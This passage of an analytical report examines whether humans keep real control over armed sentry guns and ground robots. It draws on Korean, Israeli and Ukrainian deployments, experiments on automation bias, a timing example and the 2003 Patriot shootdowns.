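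The reassurance comes from the maker, DODAAM, and SIPRI took it from a BBC article of July 2015. DODAAM knew how it had delivered the guns and perhaps what its customers told it, but a customer can presumably change the mode without telling the company. The Super aEgis II still has its two other modes, so the human decision appears to be a setting that could be changed to let the gun fire without an operator.

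The password keeps an unauthorised person from unlocking the gun, but the public description doesn't make clear whether the operator enters it for each target or once at the start of a shift. If it is once a shift, the manual command is the only safeguard against firing on a mistaken detection for the rest of that shift.

DODAAM was reportedly also working on software to distinguish friend from foe by uniform features. This could well protect the owner's soldiers, but it would do little for civilians such as farmers, who don't wear uniforms.

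It isn't clear how far South Korea has used the turret. StrategyPage reported in 2011 that the country was installing it along the DMZ, and IEEE Spectrum mentions reported tests inside the zone, but SIPRI says South Korea never fielded it there. SIPRI could be right if South Korea only tested the turret briefly, but not if it installed a row of working towers inside the zone.

### Israel's Sentry Tech

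Sentry Tech, which the Israeli arms company Rafael completed in 2007, has the clearest record of use. Israel placed the guns in small armoured towers along the Gaza border fence and connected them by fibre-optic cable to operators in a control room. Because the guns are fixed, they can rely on a cable, which a vehicle usually can't.

SIPRI describes the same handover as on the SGR-A1. The system detects a person and alerts an operator, who takes over the gun, may issue a warning, and decides whether to fire. Other sensors along the border help the operator find the target. Israeli sources have said that approving a lethal shot is complex but can be done in under two minutes, and that soldiers use the guns mostly for warning shots. They have also said that opening the tower's cover is often enough to make people retreat.

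According to published accounts, operators have shot dozens of people with Sentry Tech, the first fatally in December 2008. These decisions to fire fully meet the definition of human decisions. Whether they were good decisions depends on the orders in force and on what the operators could see, neither of which can be determined from how the gun is wired.

There appears to be no public announcement from 2025 or 2026 of a new firing mode for any of these three turrets. This is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because armies have no duty to publish their turrets' settings. The market has clearly changed, as newer turrets such as Bullfrog chiefly target drones. For that use, there is more pressure to remove the human from the firing decision and less objection to doing so. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, a radar-guided turret unveiled in May 2025, has reportedly shot down a Shahed, a long-range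 attack drone, without human input.

### Robots that attack trenches

Ukraine has the most experience with mobile armed robots. In December 2024, its troops used machines instead of infantry to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes dozens of ground vehicles and small attack drones. Some vehicles did surveillance, some cleared mines, and some fired machine guns. The drones were first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers into the target using live video.

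Russian soldiers surrendered to such machines in the summer of 2025, also in the Kharkiv region. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes a video of several small remote-controlled wagons, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, driving over open grass towards a Russian trench. A drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, then one wagon drove in and exploded while the others stopped. Soldiers in the trench held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender", and two of them climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

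This worked because the people watching could read the sign and hold back the remaining wagons. The SGR-A1's software reportedly recognises raised arms, but the Russians had raised a piece of cardboard. Distance also helped, because the operators risked only a wagon by waiting, whereas infantry a few metres from a trench have to allow for a trick and may shoot first. The video shows one case that went well, and an army has no reason to publish one in which an operator missed the sign.

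In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had, for the first time in the war, taken a position and prisoners with uncrewed systems alone. *Imagini în premieră*, a report on robot assaults by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, quotes this as a new achievement. Deccan Herald links his statement to the summer 2025 attack, so the captured position and the surrender are probably the same event. "Uncrewed systems alone" means that no infantry took part in the assault, not that the machines acted on their own. Deccan Herald calls the vehicles remotely controlled, although the same article also uses the term "automated weapons".

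Deccan Herald notes that after robots capture a trench, soldiers still have to come forward to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries.

### Forty-five days with a machine gun

Ukraine's Third Army Corps claims that in late 2025 a single DevDroid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, defended front-line positions for 45 days. The NC-13 strike company, which also carried out the summer attack, operated the robot.

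LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that a soldier can control the robot from up to 15 miles (24 kilometres) away, though the operator may have been closer. The vehicle also has software that drives it over rough ground. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, calls it remote-controlled, and neither account mentions software that chooses targets or fires. As far as anyone has reported, a soldier fired the gun and the software only did some of the driving.

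The robot left its position every two days, about 22 times in 45 days, so that a team more than two miles behind the front could maintain and reload it. Mykola Zinkevych, the company's commander, said that only the robot was present at the position. If so, the position must have been undefended during each trip unless other weapons covered it from elsewhere. The robot therefore "held" the position in a weaker sense than an infantry squad would have, although keeping a squad out of that trench for six weeks is a real gain.

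The weather was poor, and LBC reports that Russian troops were trying to get through the Ukrainian lines while ordinary drones couldn't see them. Zinkevych said that the Russians attacked daily, never worked out that a robot was at the position, and never hit it. His unit ran the operation, and Kirichenko presents the feat as a claim by army officials. It would be unusual, since most ground robots at the front last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald.

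Another unit published a video of an attack with the same type of weapon in July 2026. Antena 3 identifies the unit as the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment and quotes "Artem", commander of its drone battalion. He said that robots with 12.7-millimetre machine guns attacked alongside FPV drones, while other drones scouted and directed fire. In intercepted radio calls, he said, Russian soldiers reported a machine gun without realising that it was on a robot. One of them hid from the guns in a building, where an attack drone hit him. All the robots came back.

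Artem's account has some support from the other side. Russia's defence ministry reported two machine-gun robots in an attack near Orikhiv, in the Zaporizhzhia region, though it isn't certain that this was the same attack. His account also shows that "the operator" can mean several people. If one soldier finds a target from the air, another aims the gun and an officer orders the attack, the person who fires may know little about the target beyond what the others have said.

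### The assault by 28 robots

The largest reported robot assault seems to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to Russian footage that began circulating on 1 November 2026. According to a Russian military channel, the Ukrainian Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against positions near Lyman. Eighteen carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival.

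The Russians say they spotted the vehicles early and stopped them with FPV drones and air-dropped bombs. As of 6 November, Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack. Defence24 treats both the number and the outcome as unconfirmed. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but he too relies on the Russian video, which he notes doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack. Reported dates range from 28 to 30 October, and accounts differ on which Russian division was there.

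If the Russian account is accurate, the firing decision hardly mattered to the result. The 18 launcher vehicles had 36 shots between them, and nobody may have had the chance to authorise one. *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a more upbeat account from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, credits remote control with keeping every Ukrainian soldier out of danger. An army that loses 28 machines and no people can try again, which is roughly what Axe expects.

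Remote control also needs links that work under jamming. Axe reports that Ukrainian units fit each robot with several control systems, so an operator can switch between satellite, radio and cable.

### Which parts were automatic

Reports of these operations often use the word "robot" without distinguishing between driving, aiming and firing. In the main Ukrainian cases, each function was controlled as follows.

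| Operation | What software reportedly did | Who fired or detonated | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender in the Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | Nothing described | Remote operators | The unit, with video |
| 45-day position, late 2025 | Drove over rough ground | A remote operator | The unit's commander |
| Machine-gun attack, July 2026 | Nothing described | Probably remote operators | The unit, with video; Russia confirms a similar attack |
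| Robots landed behind Russian lines, 2026 | Drove to assigned targets, according to 24 Kanal | Operators, according to the corps | The corps; nobody has verified the self-driving |
| 28-robot assault, October 2026 | Nothing described | Remote operators, if any robot fired | Russian video and channels |

"Nothing described" is some evidence that the robots had no such software, but not proof. Ukraine wants to export these weapons, so units and makers have more reason to advertise automatic targeting than to hide it. Still, a unit might leave it out of its account to keep it secret, and a maker might add it later.

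The Third Army Corps uses heavy drones to land ground robots more than ten kilometres behind the Russian front line, a method it calls "Griffon". 24 Kanal reports that the robots then begin moving autonomously towards assigned targets, but doesn't explain how. The corps itself describes operators controlling the robots in Operation Vivaldi, its 2026 offensive near Lyman. The operators fired the robots' grenade launchers at Russian positions and then detonated the vehicles inside the fortifications, according to the corps's account as relayed by Defence24.

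The two accounts are compatible if software drove the robots and people fired the weapons. A robot bomb that drove itself to a bunker and exploded would be under human-in-the-loop control only if a person had chosen that bunker, but "assigned targets" could also mean that a person chose only the area around it.

Detonating a robot bomb is a single irreversible act, whereas the operator of a machine gun can fire a short burst, look, and stop. The explosion destroys the robot's camera as well as the target, so the operator needs another machine to see the result. But the operator can wait until the last few metres to commit, as operators did in 2025 with the wagons they held back.

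### How much of it is combat

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 25,143 missions by ground robots in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Most of them delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* from UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet. The article puts the total number of assaults by robots with turrets to date in the "dozens".

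Even if "dozens" means 100 assaults and all of them took place in August, they would make up only 0.4 per cent of that month's missions. The true share was presumably lower. Combat is plainly a small part of the total, although the figure leaves out other armed work, such as laying mines, and it isn't clear how the ministry would count a 45-day stay or an attack by 28 vehicles.

The ministry counted 9,072 ground-vehicle missions of every kind in March 2026. Deccan Herald reports that the army carried out more than 9,000 missions that month with ground vehicles armed with explosives, machine guns or other weapons, but the newspaper has almost certainly mistaken the total for the number of armed missions.

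The great majority of Ukrainian robot missions involve no decision to fire. But they could help armed robots spread faster, because they give the army vehicles, radio networks and trained drivers. UNITED24 Media describes converting an unarmed robot to an armed one as fitting a turret to the vehicle.

### What a gun adds to a patrol robot

Some robots that patrol for intruders are unarmed. When they detect a person, they send an alarm or a picture, and people decide what to do. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) used a four-legged robot like Boston Dynamics' Spot as its example. The robot had cameras, heat sensors, microphones and loudspeakers, and could navigate and recognise images by itself. The researchers left it unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry doesn't envisage armed ones.

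This robot's sensors and software are similar to a sentry gun's. SIPRI suggests that sentry guns, as armies now use them, are more accurately described as armed surveillance systems. Both the robot and the sentry gun detect a warm moving shape and alert a human, but the human has to decide something different in each case.

If an unarmed robot reports a farmer as an intruder, the guard's worst ordinary mistake is to send a patrol for nothing. The patrol sees the farmer up close, perhaps talks to him, and can correct the error. If an armed robot makes the same error, the operator can fire within seconds, based on the picture alone, before a patrol arrives. An army can still require a second check before firing, which the spoken challenge on the Korean and Israeli turrets provides to some extent.

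If the warm shape an unarmed robot detects belongs to an assault party, the robot can only watch while soldiers come up under fire. Robots are armed to spare soldiers that danger.

Keeping a robot unarmed doesn't remove every problem. The study on human control cites critics' objections to an unarmed police robot, that someone might arm it later and that police would use it disproportionately in marginalised communities. Arming such machines is ordinary practice in Ukraine, where the wagons that took the surrender in 2025 looked like garden carts. The researchers also assumed that in about eight years such a robot would no longer need continuous supervision, but still wouldn't handle unpredictable situations as well as people do. If that robot were armed and set to fire without approval, an error that would otherwise cause a false alarm could lead it to shoot someone before anyone checked.

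## Do operators judge targets independently of the machine?

On most armed ground robots in use, an operator checks the target before the gun fires. Where software has already labelled the target, as on Bullfrog, this check prevents a mistaken shot only if the operator recognises that the label is wrong, and automation bias makes operators less likely to do so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a shot at a farmer whom the software has labelled a soldier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance when a sentry doesn't search the treeline because the software hasn't marked anything there.

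Telling operators to distrust the software is not a safe rule, because people can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and her co-authors cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

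### What an independent check is worth

Suppose a robot flags 50 harmless people as threats. An operator who judges each person independently and catches 80 per cent of the errors rejects 40 flags and approves 10. A second operator has equally good judgement but approves half the flags unchecked, which makes 25 people targets. This operator checks the other 25 flags, misses a fifth of the errors and approves 5 more, for a total of 30. Both operators press the same button, and both robots' logs record 50 human decisions, although the second operator checked only 25 of the flags.

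More generally, if an operator accepts a share *a* of the flags unchecked and catches a share *c* of the errors among the rest, the operator stops *c* × (1 − *a*) of the errors. For the second operator, that is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Even an operator who never makes a mistake still approves 25 harmless people if they examine only half the flags.

Examining every flag may not be enough if the operator has only the data the software used. Suppose 1,000 harmless people walk past the robot, the software mistakes 50 of them for threats, and the operator, working alone, would mistake 20 per cent of them. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the operator wrongly approves about 10 of the 50. But a man with a rake may look armed to anyone who has only a blurred thermal image. If the operator misjudges everyone the software misjudged, he approves all 50, even after studying each one carefully.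 A drone's view from another angle or a spoken challenge helps by adding evidence the software didn't use.

Better software can also make operators less careful. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the invented example, improved software might flag only 20 harmless people instead of 50. If the operator came to trust it so much that they left 80 per cent of flags unchecked, they would still approve about 17 harmless people as targets, compared with the 10 approved by the careful operator with the worse software.

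### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how far people defer to a machine, one in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates and one online with 423 American adults.

Participants in both experiments played the operator of an armed drone on 12 flights. On each flight they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion next, and the participant answered again. Finally, the participant chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children,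 and of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot did not process the photographs. It disagreed with the participant in half the trials, regardless of who was right. When it introduced itself, it said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the participant's. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
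|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants who ignored the robot would have kept their original accuracy. The drop applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed with them. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy across all trials was probably about 63 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online.

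Agreement also had a less visible effect. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was as random as the disagreement. On a real robot, agreement between the operator and the software may seem like independent confirmation even when only one of them has any evidence.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, a physically present life-sized humanoid had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. Online, a plain device that gave its verdicts in a text box led people to change their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, only a few percentage points less than the versions that talked. This makes the results more relevant to weapons, whose operators usually see a label on a screen rather than a talking robot.

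Some findings are more encouraging. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. They were also less likely to change correct answers than incorrect ones, and those who kept their answers had been more confident to begin with.

Participants would have found it hard to tell from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have inferred it. Suppose a student is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the student should expect the robot to be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements, and so ought to switch. The student should also expect to disagree with the robot on four or five of 12 flights. The students saw six disagreements, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice. Their mistake was to believe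 that the robot was good at the task, and they had little chance of finding out otherwise. The operator of an armed robot may be no better off, because nobody may ever identify the person who was shot.

The experiments show that people will give up a judgement that is better than chance for worthless advice, even when told to imagine that children may die. But the experiments can't show how often soldiers would approve a wrong shot, because the participants were students and members of the public who had to remember a symbol that had vanished, whereas a gun operator can usually keep looking at the target. Holbrook and colleagues also write that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful.

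### Aircraft in nine countries

People deferred less in a much larger survey experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's features, such as the shape of its wings and tail, with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft.

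After most of these judgements, participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of trials with advice.

That is far lower than the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone task, but the studies counted changes differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted them only when the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn counted them over all the advice, including advice that matched the participant's answer. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the participant in about half the trials. If, in addition, few people abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, participants changed their answers in roughly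 46 per cent of the disagreements. That is still lower than in the drone task, but not much lower than the students' rate.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know.

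There is little evidence for the top of that curve, because three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum and only 25 out of 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also does not by itself show automation bias, since someone who switches to correct advice has used the machine well.

A person's own skill had a similar effect. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer on an algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who identified none correctly. An operator who can read a thermal image well can compare the machine's judgement with their own.

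### Do military cadets do better?

Members of the public don't fire armed robots, so the most relevant experiment is one that tested military cadets. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

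On the easier aircraft, where participants could see from the picture that the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets' predicted rate of following it was 8.3 per cent, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. If a robot flagged 50 harmless people and cadets followed its advice at that rate, they would approve about four of them as targets, in addition to any they misjudged by themselves.

It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They had more experience with AI and were taught to use it critically. Kahn and colleagues favour this explanation but say they can't prove it. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, while the comparison group managed 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparison group came from nine countries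 and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI mistakes a common experience. Fewer than half the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group switched almost equally often either way. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in an army with honest test reports, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A soldier who relies on such descriptions would also trust a badly tested gun if its manufacturer called it thoroughly tested.

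Cadets and the comparison group appeared equally prone to algorithm aversion, at 44 and 45 per cent of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include cases where the participant already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, since every piece of advice concerned an aircraft that the participant had already seen. Its results therefore do not apply to the person outside the cropped picture, whom the operator never judges.

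### Cadets who distrusted the robot and followed it anyway

An operator approving a shot may have to make a moral judgement as well as identify the target. The operator may be fairly sure that a man is a soldier and still have to decide how much risk to the farmer beside him is acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on such decisions with 62 American cadets.

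For three months, 41 of the cadets worked with a robot assistant in a command-and-control simulation, and 21 worked with a human in the same role. Each cadet then had to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. The option with the fewest total deaths, four million, sacrificed all the civilians, while the option that saved every civilian resulted in six million deaths. Cadets chose once without advice, again after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths.

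In their written reasons, the cadets were more sceptical of the robot than of the human adviser. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, whereas nobody with a human adviser doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning. But just under half of each group changed their answer after the initial recommendation (20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the advice was reversed.

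The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Every group also received advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked the same question again with a different emphasis. The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake. About a third of the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and useful reflection may well explain that change.

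The gap between what the cadets wrote and what they chose has parallels in other research. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which people's stated trust in a machine was a poor guide to how much they relied on it. An army that asks its operators whether they trust the software therefore can't learn from their answers whether they check it.

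### Why the results differ

The rates most likely differ because people had different amounts of evidence of their own. In the drone task, participants could no longer see the symbol and were only about 55 per cent confident in their initial answers. The West Point figures are for the easier aircraft, whose features participants could see well enough to check against the guide. The cadets in the moral study needed no evidence to know what they valued, and most of those who had followed the initial recommendation moved back towards protecting civilians as soon as the advice allowed it.

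People's beliefs about the machine probably mattered too. The online participants in the drone experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. West Point cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public comparison group tended to agree.

If this explanation is right, the same soldier could be a good check on the software in one situation and a poor one in another. An operator with a clear daytime picture and half a minute to study it can check the label against the picture. At night, with only a grey blur on the screen, the operator is closer to the position of the students in the drone task. Operators will therefore tend to defer most at night, when the software is also more likely to be wrong.

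### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making operators judge the target before they see the machine's label may not be enough to keep their decisions independent. Participants in all of these experiments judged first, and many still changed their judgements after seeing advice that disagreed. In the example with 50 harmless people, the careful operator initially rejects 40. If the software's label then appeared and the operator reversed 58 per cent of those rejections, as the students did, another 23 people would be approved, making 33 in total. The real figure would probably be lower, because people are reluctant to change a judgement from civilian to enemy. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much judging first helps.

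Love and colleagues examined what people do with an initial judgement once they have made it. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange dots on a screen, saw a machine's estimate, and then gave a final answer. Researchers measure the machine's influence as the weight of advice:

(final answer − initial answer) ÷ (machine's answer − initial answer)

Someone who initially says 40 per cent, sees the machine's 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the machine, and 1 means adopting its answer. Some participants changed how much they trusted the machine when its answer was far from theirs, but most simply averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable for estimating dots, but an operator has to either fire or hold fire. A final answer that is partly the machine's is also no longer an independent check on it.

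A designer could keep the check independent by making the operator's initial judgement binding. If the operator marked somebody as harmless before seeing the label, the gun could not fire at that person until someone else had looked at different evidence. In the example, it would then no longer matter how easily the operator could be persuaded. However, an attacker wrongly marked as harmless would gain time, and the rule would be useless against several drones arriving together because nobody would have time for a second look.

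Holbrook and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can rely on a machine. An operator might get the machine's advice only after a delay or on request. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust in this way, but the benefit may not carry over to someone under fire because their participants were planning healthy meals.

Displaying the software's uncertainty is cheaper and takes less time. A general warning does not seem to be enough, since the robot in the drone task said that it was fallible and people deferred to it anyway. Specific information about testing did influence the West Point cadets. Neither experiment tested a score for each target, such as "soldier, 62 per cent", which is what recognition software can most easily provide. Such a score would help only if it reflected the software's lower reliability in unfamiliar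 conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Software can give a high score to that kind of mistake, in which case both the score and the label would be misleading.

Longer explanations can backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got users to check the machine's output themselves. Operators of robots like those at Fort Knox could do this with the full video or a drone's view, if they had time.

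The evidence for training is promising but indirect, because none of these studies trained one group of soldiers and compared it with an untrained group. In the nine-country results, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none. A one-day course that mostly demonstrates how well the gun works might therefore bring untrained soldiers to the level of knowledge where reliance on AI is highest. Practice at reading thermal images without any software might do more good, since people who were better at the task deferred less. An army could test the effect of training by planting known false targets in exercises and counting how many the operators approve.

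None of these remedies will help much if orders discourage checking. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior officers rather than a biased operator. According to Horowitz and Kahn, established practice favoured the automated settings before the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. Operators will soon learn to approve targets if they have to explain every refusal to a superior but never an approval.

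## Does human control hold when time, radio links and attention run short?

The volunteers and cadets in the experiments judged one target at a time, without jamming. An operator guarding a border may have to answer several alarms within seconds, over a link that keeps dropping out, after an uneventful night.

### Twenty seconds at the fence

Suppose a man runs from a treeline towards an armed robot 100 metres away at 5 metres a second. He reaches it in 20 seconds. The software takes 3 seconds to classify him, and the link takes 1 second in total to send the picture and return the command. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 8 to judge whether the man is a threat, and 1 to give the command. That adds up to 18 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds before the man reaches the robot.

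Those 2 seconds are not enough time to call out a challenge and hear an answer, or to fly a drone over for a second view. Firing the gun also takes part of that time.

If another man starts running one second later, his alarm reaches the operator while the operator still has 13 seconds of work to do on the earlier one. After that wait, the operator goes through the usual steps and decides 31 seconds after this man began to run, 11 seconds too late. An operator who was expecting the alarm could save the 5 seconds it takes to notice it but would still be 6 seconds late. To meet the deadline, the operator would also have to cut the time for judgement from 8 seconds to 2.

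| Control mode | First runner | Second runner |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | No alarm sounds. The operator has 10 seconds to spot him on the video and aim | The operator probably doesn't see him in time |
| Human-in-the-loop | The decision comes with 2 seconds to spare | The decision comes 11 seconds late, and the gun holds fire meanwhile |
| Human-on-the-loop | A veto arrives with 2 seconds to spare | The gun fires 11 seconds before a veto could arrive |
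| Human-out-of-the-loop | The gun can fire after 3 seconds | The gun can fire after 3 seconds |

The on-the-loop row assumes the gun does not fire until the man arrives. If it fired 5 seconds after classifying him, a veto would come 10 seconds too late, even for the first runner.

Human control holds in the narrow sense with the in-the-loop gun, but if the second runner is attacking, the operator decides too late to protect the soldiers behind it. The on-the-loop gun kills the runner even if he is a farmer running from something.

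The result in this example depends heavily on how far away the sensors detect the man. If they detect him at 300 metres, he needs a minute to arrive, and the operator can deal with both runners with time to spare. As on the Korean border, though, longer-range sensors give the operator more time mainly on open ground.

Manufacturers offer to save time by speeding up the machine's share of the work. In November 2026 ARX Robotics announced that two of its tracked Gereon robots had scouted for British troops in Kenya and sent targets straight into the army's digital targeting network. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* repeats the company's claim of a tenfold gain in speed. The Polish technology site Chip.pl points out that the company published neither its method nor any before-and-after times.

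In the runner example, the software and the link use only 4 of the 18 seconds, so making both ten times faster saves 3.6 seconds. A tenfold cut in the whole sequence would leave 1.8 seconds, but the judgement alone takes 8. The claim about Kenya could still be true without anyone judging faster, because passing a scout's report to an artillery unit can involve a lot of waiting and retyping that software could remove. Control depends on whether the operator gets the time saved or has to handle more targets with it.

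### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of operators working under such time pressure comes from Patriot, a US Army air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in the field, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The semi-automatic mode is human-in-the-loop, and the automatic mode is human-on-the-loop.

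Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US Army system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to tell apart. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they turned it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army trusted it far too much afterward.

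Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

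The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory factors, including a fault in the Tornado's IFF that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the descending Tornado met them. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command nonetheless found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

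Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody died. Commanders had already decided after the Tornado shootdown to take a second look before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, but found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identifies the pilot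 who died as Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30.

Commanders had added a human step to make the system safer, but the step became a trigger, and the person using it either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do. An armed ground robot could have the same flaw. If its software keeps selecting targets while the gun is on safe, a soldier who arms it "just to be prepared" may be authorising a shot.

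### Who actually decided?

Accounts conflict on which control mode Patriot was in. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which says Patriot recommended the shot at the F/A-18 and an operator approved it without independently examining the information. On that account, a human was in the loop. In Hawley's version, nobody approved a shot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This fits the British summary, which says the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves.

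One reason to prefer Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case is that he led the Army's own human-factors work after the war, though he calls his paper a mostly personal story. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because in every version a person took an action that led to the launch, and that person either lacked evidence beyond what the machine supplied or didn't use it.

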